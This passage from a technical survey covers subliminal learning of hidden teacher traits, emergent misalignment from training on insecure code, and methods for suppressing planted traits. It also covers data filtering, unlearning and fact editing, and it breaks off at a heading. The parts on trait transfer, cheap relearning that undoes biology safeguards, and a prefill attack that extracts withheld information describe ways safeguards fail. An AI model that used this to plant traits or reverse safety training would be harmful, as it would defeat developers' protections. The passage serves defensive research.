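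A developer who switches to an unrelated base model therefore runs much less risk than one who fine-tunes a model on the output of a related one. Using a related model is convenient, and Vo and colleagues mention developers who fine-tune a base model on answers from its own chat version.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank training (LoRA). In their tests with 10,000 examples, the effect was strongest at medium ranks, faded at low and high ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training. If that held generally, subliminal learning would not be a concern for developers who train all the weights.

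Feng and colleagues have since shown that Nief and colleagues' finding doesn't hold. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but the lowest ranks need larger steps. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 different examples, full training also passed on the preference strongly. That is a large dataset, but developers already use hundreds of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning.

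Repeating a small dataset was less effective than using more data. High-rank students trained on 10,000 examples 40 times showed less of the preference than students trained on 25,800 examples twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many trainable weights can memorise a small dataset, while a larger dataset makes it easier to learn what all the examples have in common. Limiting the weights has a similar effect because it restricts the student to simple changes, of which a single vector is among the simplest.

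Two other results support the view that LoRA isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), training all of a model's weights on 10,000 examples passed on a preference with plain gradient descent, but not with AdamW, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did, even when all their weights were trained.

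The evidence on preventing this transfer is less settled. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving away from the original model made it stronger. But *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty that started strong and weakened during training substantially reduced the transfer in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Timing may explain the difference, since a penalty that began early worked better than a constant or late one. Until someone compares the two approaches on the same data, developers shouldn't assume that such a penalty is safe.

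### Emergent misalignment

Training data with a visible fault can also make a model behave badly outside the narrow task it was trained on, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming.

Unlike the number sequences, insecure code contains a fault that a reviewer can find. But a filter that looks for harmful advice would pass it, because it contains no advice. The developer also can't predict the damage from the task alone, since a model could in principle learn to write bad code without changing in any other way. That narrow change seems harder to learn than a broad one. Feng and colleagues note that other researchers obtained a narrowly misaligned model only by adding a KL penalty that kept it close to the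 original.

Emergent misalignment may have an explanation similar to that of subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues cite work that links it to directions in the activations. If one direction makes a model more likely to do harm in general, shifting the activations along it will also make insecure code more likely, and training may produce that shift more easily than a special rule for code. Later training can suppress the harmful answers, but a developer would rather prevent them.

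### Changing what a model learns from the same data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning something unwanted by deleting the examples that teach it, as they do when they filter pretraining data. But they may need those examples for something else. Several newer methods keep most of the data and change how the model trains on it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes a concept from the activations during training. The developer finds directions that represent the unwanted concept and collects them as the columns of a matrix $V$, at right angles to each other and of length 1. During fine-tuning, each vector of activations $h$ becomes

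$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) uses a projection to delete a concept during training. Training then can't lower the loss by relying more on that concept, so it has to fit the examples in some other way. According to *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold in a test of emergent misalignment, without changing the data or making the model worse at the task it was being trained on.

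Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. Suppose an example answer contains "goblin" at a point where the model gives that word a probability of 1%. The loss on the word is 4.6, and training pushes its score up with a strength of $1 - 0.01$, or 0.99. If the prompt also includes an instruction to mention goblins, the model might already give the word 50%. The loss is then 0.69 and the push is 0.5. The model learns less of the habit because the prompt already accounts for much of it, and the developer deletes the instruction after training.

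Steering can be used in the same way. The developer adds a vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait, and removes the vector afterwards. Here steering is a training-time method because it is meant to change what the model learns.

Reward shaping corrects the reward directly. If $s_u(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait $u$, the new reward is

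$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but a faulty reward scores the one with a goblin 0.2 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal preference training multiplies the odds of the goblin answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. If $s_u$ is 1 for the goblin answer and 0 for the other, setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 cancels the advantage. A larger $\lambda$ makes the goblin answer less likely than before training.

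Token filtering, the most literal of these methods, uses a classifier to mark the tokens that express the trait. The developer then leaves those tokens out of training and keeps the rest of the answer.

### Planted goblins and other traits

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared four of these methods, all but CAFT, on traits they had planted in the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public collection of data for SFT and preference training. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to show a trait. For 5% of the preference prompts, they made new pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The five traits were a habit of bringing up goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence.

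A small share of bad data had a large effect. In the goblin experiment, the model discussed goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping reduced the planted traits fairly consistently. Token filtering did worse on the broad traits, but not on the goblin habit, because that habit consists of particular words. Overconfidence might come from a missing "perhaps" or the order of an argument, so there may be no token to remove.

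The ranking changed when Bhalla and colleagues turned to habits that models learn from Dolci itself, such as excessive bold type, emoji, tables and dashes. Token filtering and reward shaping did best, returning the formatting to about its level before preference training, mostly without harming the model's other abilities. But they were not very precise, because training against one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. This suggests that many of the classifiers had detected a general showy style.

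Preference training on Dolci had also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that improved refusals fairly consistently across four models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Filtering can stop a model from learning a bad behaviour, but a large $\lambda$ can teach it the opposite behaviour. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

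| Method | Planted traits | Formatting | Weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Reduced fairly consistently | Among the two best | Best |
| Token or data filtering | Less reliable on broad traits | Among the two best | Blocks the lesson but can't reverse it |
| Steering | Reduced fairly consistently | Less effective | Worked only after a redesign |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced fairly consistently | Less effective | No consistent improvement |

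Bhalla and colleagues had less success with faults that appeared only on certain topics, such as flattery in answers about physics and fan fiction with questionable content. For each of four such faults, the best method reduced the fault on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for made-up links in answers on sensitive subjects. The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers removed matching examples from the preference data. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, so the model had probably learned the behaviour before preference training began. Cleaning only the data from the last stage of training may therefore fail to remove a behaviour.

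### Traits that nobody has named

Reward shaping requires a score for the trait, CAFT requires the directions that represent it in the model's activations, and inoculation prompting requires a description of it. But with subliminal learning, the developer may not know that there is a trait to look for.

Tests should also cover traits related to the most likely one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with many preferences and measured how much the probability of each possible answer grew. Data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. That answer often belonged to the same family of colours, animals or cities.

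Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to search without a name. The developer has one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, then trains a separate copy of the same base model on each. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change in the weights and $S$ the covariance of the changes across datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is

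$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

The method assumes that a trait enters every dataset to about the same degree, while skills vary with the task. Suppose the changes along a coding direction average 10 with a variance of 25, and those along an owl direction average 1 with a variance of 0.01. If the two are uncorrelated, dividing each average by its variance gives 0.4 for coding and 100 for owls, so the owl change stands out because it is steadier, even though it is smaller.

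The developer can then exaggerate the change along $\hat u$ and see what the model starts to talk about, or subtract it to suppress the trait. In tests with seven kinds of task, Egan and colleagues recovered the animal preferences they had given their teacher models and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. But the formula always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to work out whether that direction represents a preference or just a skill that all the tasks share.

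## Removing knowledge through data filtering or unlearning

A developer may want a model not to know something, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Deleting the relevant text from the pretraining data keeps the knowledge out. Unlearning is meant to remove it from a finished model with a short round of further training. Pretraining a large model again is extremely expensive, so developers would choose unlearning if it worked as well.

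### Deleting whole documents

Filtering the training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whoever runs such a model can switch off an output filter, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep out biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their full filter has two stages:

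1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look, and they stay in.
2. A classifier reads the other documents and drops those it judges to be about the unwanted biology.

The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

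The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their unrelated abilities didn't decline. Circuit breakers, a training method that scrambles a model's activations on forbidden topics, gave similar results at first. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, while it left the filtered models without the biology knowledge. The filtered models also resisted training on the risky biology itself for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

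Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, since reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who has suitable text to train on, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own tests used models that predict protein sequences, with viral proteins deleted from their training data. The largest, with 3 billion weights, became worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80.

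A filter can't stop a model from learning the deleted text if the model is later trained on it. The model is then learning the text for the first time, so this doesn't mean that the filter had only hidden the knowledge.

Filtering the training data also can't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a biology paper along with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. Mixing false biology into the training data often raised the models' scores on the real questions, and the team suspects that even false biology helped the models guess well.

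The filters that developers describe for their own products can be much less specific. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing personal data and explicit content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future training.

### Deleting single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because the models they could afford to train were too small to know much about weapons, and they wanted to keep the neighbouring subject of biology. An article about growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence about E. coli. That sentence would teach the model a little medicine, but deleting the whole article to remove it would lose everything else in it.

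Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program. They then tried two treatments, loss masking and token removal. Loss masking works like token filtering against unwanted traits, in that the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a "hidden" marker, so the model never sees the original token.

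Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering.

Compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size when developers scale the training text to match. A 7,000-fold slowdown is therefore like shrinking the model from 1.8 billion weights to about 21 million, but only for medical text. That is smaller than any model in the study, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a curve beyond the data. In one answer, a filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so the effect isn't in doubt.

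Token filtering slightly lowered scores on questions about biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a comparison of models with 521 million weights, it preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The gap in medical knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, since a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

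### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model that has no knowledge of a subject may also fail to recognise attempts to misuse it. *Filtering vs finetuning*, a 2021 blog post, raises this objection, using racism as an example. A model that has never been trained on a racist document may still be able to write a racist essay on request, because it has learned how to write essays. The author would rather let the model learn about racism and then fine-tune it to argue against racism.

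Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could learn to refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Document filtering worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

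So a token-filtered model can still learn how to behave on the subject it is missing. Rathi and Radford think this is easy because the model only has to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. But they also found that filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. That is a problem because recognising misuse usually means telling harmful questions from harmless ones within the same subject. Their result answers the objection if the developer is content to refuse the whole subject, but it doesn't help much if the model should advise doctors and refuse people who want to poison someone.

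Even after harmful text is removed, a model may be able to work out harmful information from the harmless text that remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Safe Data* by building an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Stating that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming drug B as a way to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers deleted only the harmful statements and trained a small model to refuse requests for that information. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the model still gave the harmful information 30.6% of the time.

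Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought that rate close to zero but also reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. This case is especially hard for filtering because each harmful statement is a safe one in reverse. Some real subjects may be similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists cybersecurity as an open question, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

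Li and colleagues got better results by teaching the model during pretraining to recognise harm. They inserted the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each passage of training text. With matching fine-tuning, this cut the attack's success rate to 7.6%, and accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering depends on correct labels, which are hard to get. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is right about only 44% of the documents it flags when it catches 98% of the hazardous ones. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps all the text but controls which weights learn from it. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

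| Text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly about the unwanted subject | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Clearly about something else | Off | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All of them |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network has already practised working without them.

The method still works when some labels are missing because, once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it,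 less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

They then trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. To test the removal, they fine-tuned the model on biology text until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did, which took 92 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 92 million. They also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model so that unwanted text produces activations close to a random vector. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million tokens to relearn the biology.

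Gradient masking resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did, and it preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. With equal compute, the model's general ability was slightly weaker, which may explain some of the resistance. When the researchers stopped training a filtered model early to match that weaker ability, the two models behaved alike in the later stages of relearning.

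The same idea can produce several versions of a model from one training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module gave nearly the same result as training on filtered data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach from knowledge to behaviour by directing unwanted behaviours learned during reinforcement learning into a removable adapter.

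### Training in reverse

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the loss on the unwanted text. Ordinary training raises a token's score with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push weakens as the model learns. Gradient ascent lowers the score with the same strength, so the push grows as the model forgets, from 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01. The loss, $-\log p$, also has no upper limit, so the process never converges.

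This is one reason why gradient ascent damages general ability. Another is that a passage about viruses consists mostly of ordinary words and grammar, which the model unlearns along with the virology. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, counts catastrophic loss of general ability among the risks of methods that change the weights. The usual remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep:

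$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ protects general ability better but weakens the unlearning.

Gradient ascent does less harm when used occasionally during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary steps. The ordinary steps probably repair most of the damage to general language ability. The table gives the results for models of about a billion weights. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

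| Method | Change in loss on general text | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

Gradient ascent during pretraining made relearning about 20 times slower than it was with document filtering alone. All four amounts of data needed for relearning are tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining. Some of this quick relearning is probably just the model picking up the style of medical papers. On medical exam questions, gradient ascent's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning.

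Token filtering needed only about twice as much text as document filtering here. This is consistent with the 7,000-fold slowdown, which describes how little medicine the model knows to begin with, not how long it takes to learn. Rathi and Radford's own relearning test was more favourable to token filtering, since their largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU.

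### Prompts and filters on unlearning benchmarks

For some time, researchers judged unlearning mainly by what a model wrote. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and Smith (2024) examined how well a plain instruction or an output filter would do on the same tests.

Thaker and colleagues compared a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books with the original model, which they told to answer as if it had never known them. GPT-4 rated how much familiarity with the books each answer to 300 questions seemed to show. The instruction halved the original model's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it further. With the instruction, the larger Llama 2 13B did better than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 did better still, though comparing different models favours the instruction. The instruction also reduced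 the 7B model's accuracy on a test of common sense from 58% to 19%, while fine-tuning reduced it only to 56%.

The other test, TOFU, uses 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. The instruction had no effect, but a filter worked well. Thaker and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each answer contained information about the authors to be forgotten, and replaced the answer with a refusal if it did. The system refused 92% to 98% of the questions about those authors and still answered more than 99% of the others correctly. GPT-4 had an advantage because it had generated the dataset. With Llama 2 7B as the filter and ten authors to forget, the system answered only 10% of the other questions correctly.

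These results can support the view that filters are enough. People who use a model through a company's website see only its output, and a good filter can keep information out of that output as well as unlearning can. Thaker and colleagues add that if the old weights are already public, unlearning can't withdraw them. But they assumed that users wouldn't try to trick the system.

The results also show that the benchmarks can't distinguish hiding knowledge from removing it, so a score that a filter can achieve is not evidence that a method has removed anything. The two conclusions are compatible, and Thaker and colleagues drew both. They recommended guardrails for some uses and called for tests that could distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning.

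### Retraining on some of the facts

Suppose a developer retrains a model on a fact that it had supposedly forgotten, and the model then knows it. The fact may have been there all along, or the model may have just learned it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
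2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, which in their experiments meant 628 questions.
4. Ask about the remaining 157, which were not part of the retraining.

The retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts. If it answers those correctly more often than chance, the information must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger express complete removal as

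$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer to a question, $U(\theta)$ is the set of weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should give no hint of the difference.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They then retrained the unlearned model and the original in the same way, and divided the unlearned model's accuracy on facts held out of the retraining by the original's. For facts from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every method. In one series of tests, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the unlearned facts.

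The one exception involved names and birth years that the researchers invented and taught to the model by fine-tuning before applying the same methods. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After RMU, it was still high.

The test seems sound. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran gradient difference on the second half, so the facts must still have been in the model. Accuracy on the "forgotten" birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

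Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. This looks more likely than the other possible explanation, that random birthdays have no connection to anything else the model knows, so relearning some of them doesn't help with the rest. The exact years of historical events are nearly as isolated, and those did return. However, the evidence for Deeb and Roger's explanation depends on a single dataset of invented facts. If they are right, TOFU probably makes unlearning look more thorough than it is, because models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning.

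A model could pass this test and still contain the facts, for instance if the unlearning method had hidden each one in a different part of the network. The facts must also be independent of each other, so the test doesn't work for a skill such as programming.

More recent work has found the same weakness. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that, in a test on news articles, knowledge returned after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that this happens because most methods change the strongest patterns in the activations, which are the easiest to restore. A method that targets weaker patterns resisted relearning better.

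### What "unlearning" should mean

Part of the trouble is that researchers use one word for several aims. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of training data. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the part to forget, the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model trained on $D$ without $F$:

$$\text{Dist}\big(\text{Unlearn}(\theta_D, F),\ \theta_{D \setminus F}\big) \le \tau$$

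"Dist" is some measure of the difference between the models the two procedures tend to produce, and $\tau$ is the largest difference the developer will accept. Yoon and colleagues would give methods with other aims other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal. They examined four well-known benchmarks by this standard.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
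| TOFU | How the model rates true and false answers about the invented authors | Yes, but some later studies leave it out |
| MUSE | Several things, including copied text, remembered facts and privacy leaks | For privacy leaks, but not for copied text or remembered facts |
| RWKU | Whether real-world knowledge comes out under many kinds of prompt | No |
| WMDP | Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No |

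Without that comparison, a lower score can wrongly look better. A model that had never seen the deleted text might still answer partly correctly, from general knowledge or a good guess. A model that refuses every question scores lower but behaves less like the retrained one.

The stricter meaning suits a legal duty to delete someone's data, where the developer knows which records to remove. It suits dangerous knowledge less well, because no particular set of documents contains all of it. It can also conflict with Deeb and Roger's standard. A model retrained without one article about the World Health Organization would still learn the founding year from thousands of other pages, so unlearning that article perfectly, in Yoon and colleagues' sense, would leave the year in the weights.

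Unlearning can also remove specific answers but leave the skill a model gained from them. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that trained on mathematical solutions without permission and must now unlearn them. It might fail every question from that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of it. Testing it only on those questions would miss this, but comparing it with a model retrained without the dataset could reveal it.

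## Finding and editing where an association is stored

Most unlearning methods train on the unwanted text and let training determine which weights change. If a developer could find the few weights that hold an association, rewriting only those should do much less damage. Researchers have tried this mainly on single facts, such as which city a landmark is in. The edits often work, at least on direct questions, but it is much more doubtful that they work because the researchers found where the fact is stored.

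### Tracing one fact

Activation patching means running a model on one text while replacing some of its activations with ones saved from another run. If the answer changes, the replaced activations carried something the answer depends on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a version for facts, causal tracing, which compares three kinds of run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give probabilities for the first two, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

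1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all the activations. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model has lost the subject of the sentence, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the saved vector from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

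The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. The effect of restoring a vector $h$ is

$$\text{IE}(h) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

If restoring one vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to a hypothetical 0.6, the effect would be 0.599 out of a possible 0.922, or 65%. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location somewhat less precise.

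Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only the feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention output recovered just 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

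They used this to propose how the model recalls a fact. As the model processes the last token of a name, feed-forward networks in the middle layers add what the model has memorised about the thing named. Attention in later layers then copies that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

### Feed-forward networks as memories

The proposal builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a paper from 2020. A feed-forward network's output is a sum over its neurons:

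$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i \phi(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, and $\phi$ is a simple function that mostly suppresses negative numbers. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the output in proportion to that response. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each key matches certain patterns in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow them. A layer usually has four times as many neurons as $x$ has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

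Meng and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale. They treat the whole second matrix of the network, $W$, as one memory. The key $k$ is now the list of all the neurons' activations when the model processes "Space Needle", and the value is what the network outputs, $Wk$. To change the fact, they change $W$ so that the same key produces a new value $v$. Their method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified form of it:

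$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The added matrix has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. A rank-1 LoRA adapter has the same form, but here the change is calculated from a formula instead of learned through training.

For a small example, let $W$ be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. Then $v - Wk$ is $(-1,1)$, $k^\top k$ is 1, and

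$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited subject | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (0,1), a subject with nothing in common | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,1), a subject that partly overlaps | (1,1) | (0,2) |

The edit produces the intended output for the target key and doesn't change the output for the unrelated key, but it also changes the output for the overlapping one. For any other key $x$, the output moves by $(v - Wk)$ times $k^\top x / k^\top k$, so the unintended change grows with the overlap. Real keys have thousands of numbers and overlap at least slightly with many others.

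The full version of ROME takes account of how often keys occur. It replaces $k^\top$ in the added matrix with $(C^{-1}k)^\top$, where $C$ summarises the keys that come up in a sample of Wikipedia, and rescales to match. If (1,1) came up constantly in the example and (0,1) hardly ever, the result would be close to

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix still sends (1,0) to (0,1), and it now leaves (1,1) unchanged. But it sends (0,1) to (1,0), so the edit damages the rarer key instead.

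The formula also requires $k$ and $v$. For $k$, Meng and colleagues average the activations at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random lead-ins. For $v$, they use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model output "Paris", with a KL penalty so that the model still completes "Space Needle is a" as before. The procedure writes a stronger competing association into one layer without erasing the association with Seattle.

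On 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one every time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures. In one test, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed in the same field as before.

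ROME changes one fact at a time, in one direction, so Meng and colleagues never intended it as a practical tool. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### The gap between tracing and editing

If a fact is stored in a particular place, editing the model there should work better than editing it elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, already produced correctly. They traced where each fact seemed to be stored, then used ROME to replace it with a false one, editing each of several layers separately. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

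The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 changed them.

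Part of this is a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including making the true answer less probable without supplying a new one, which is closer to what a developer trying to remove something would do. Across these tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

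Meng and colleagues had reported that editing works best near the layers where tracing effects peak. Their result compares averages over many facts, so both results can be right. Some layers are better for editing in general, but tracing a particular fact doesn't seem to show where to edit that fact.

### Explanations for the gap

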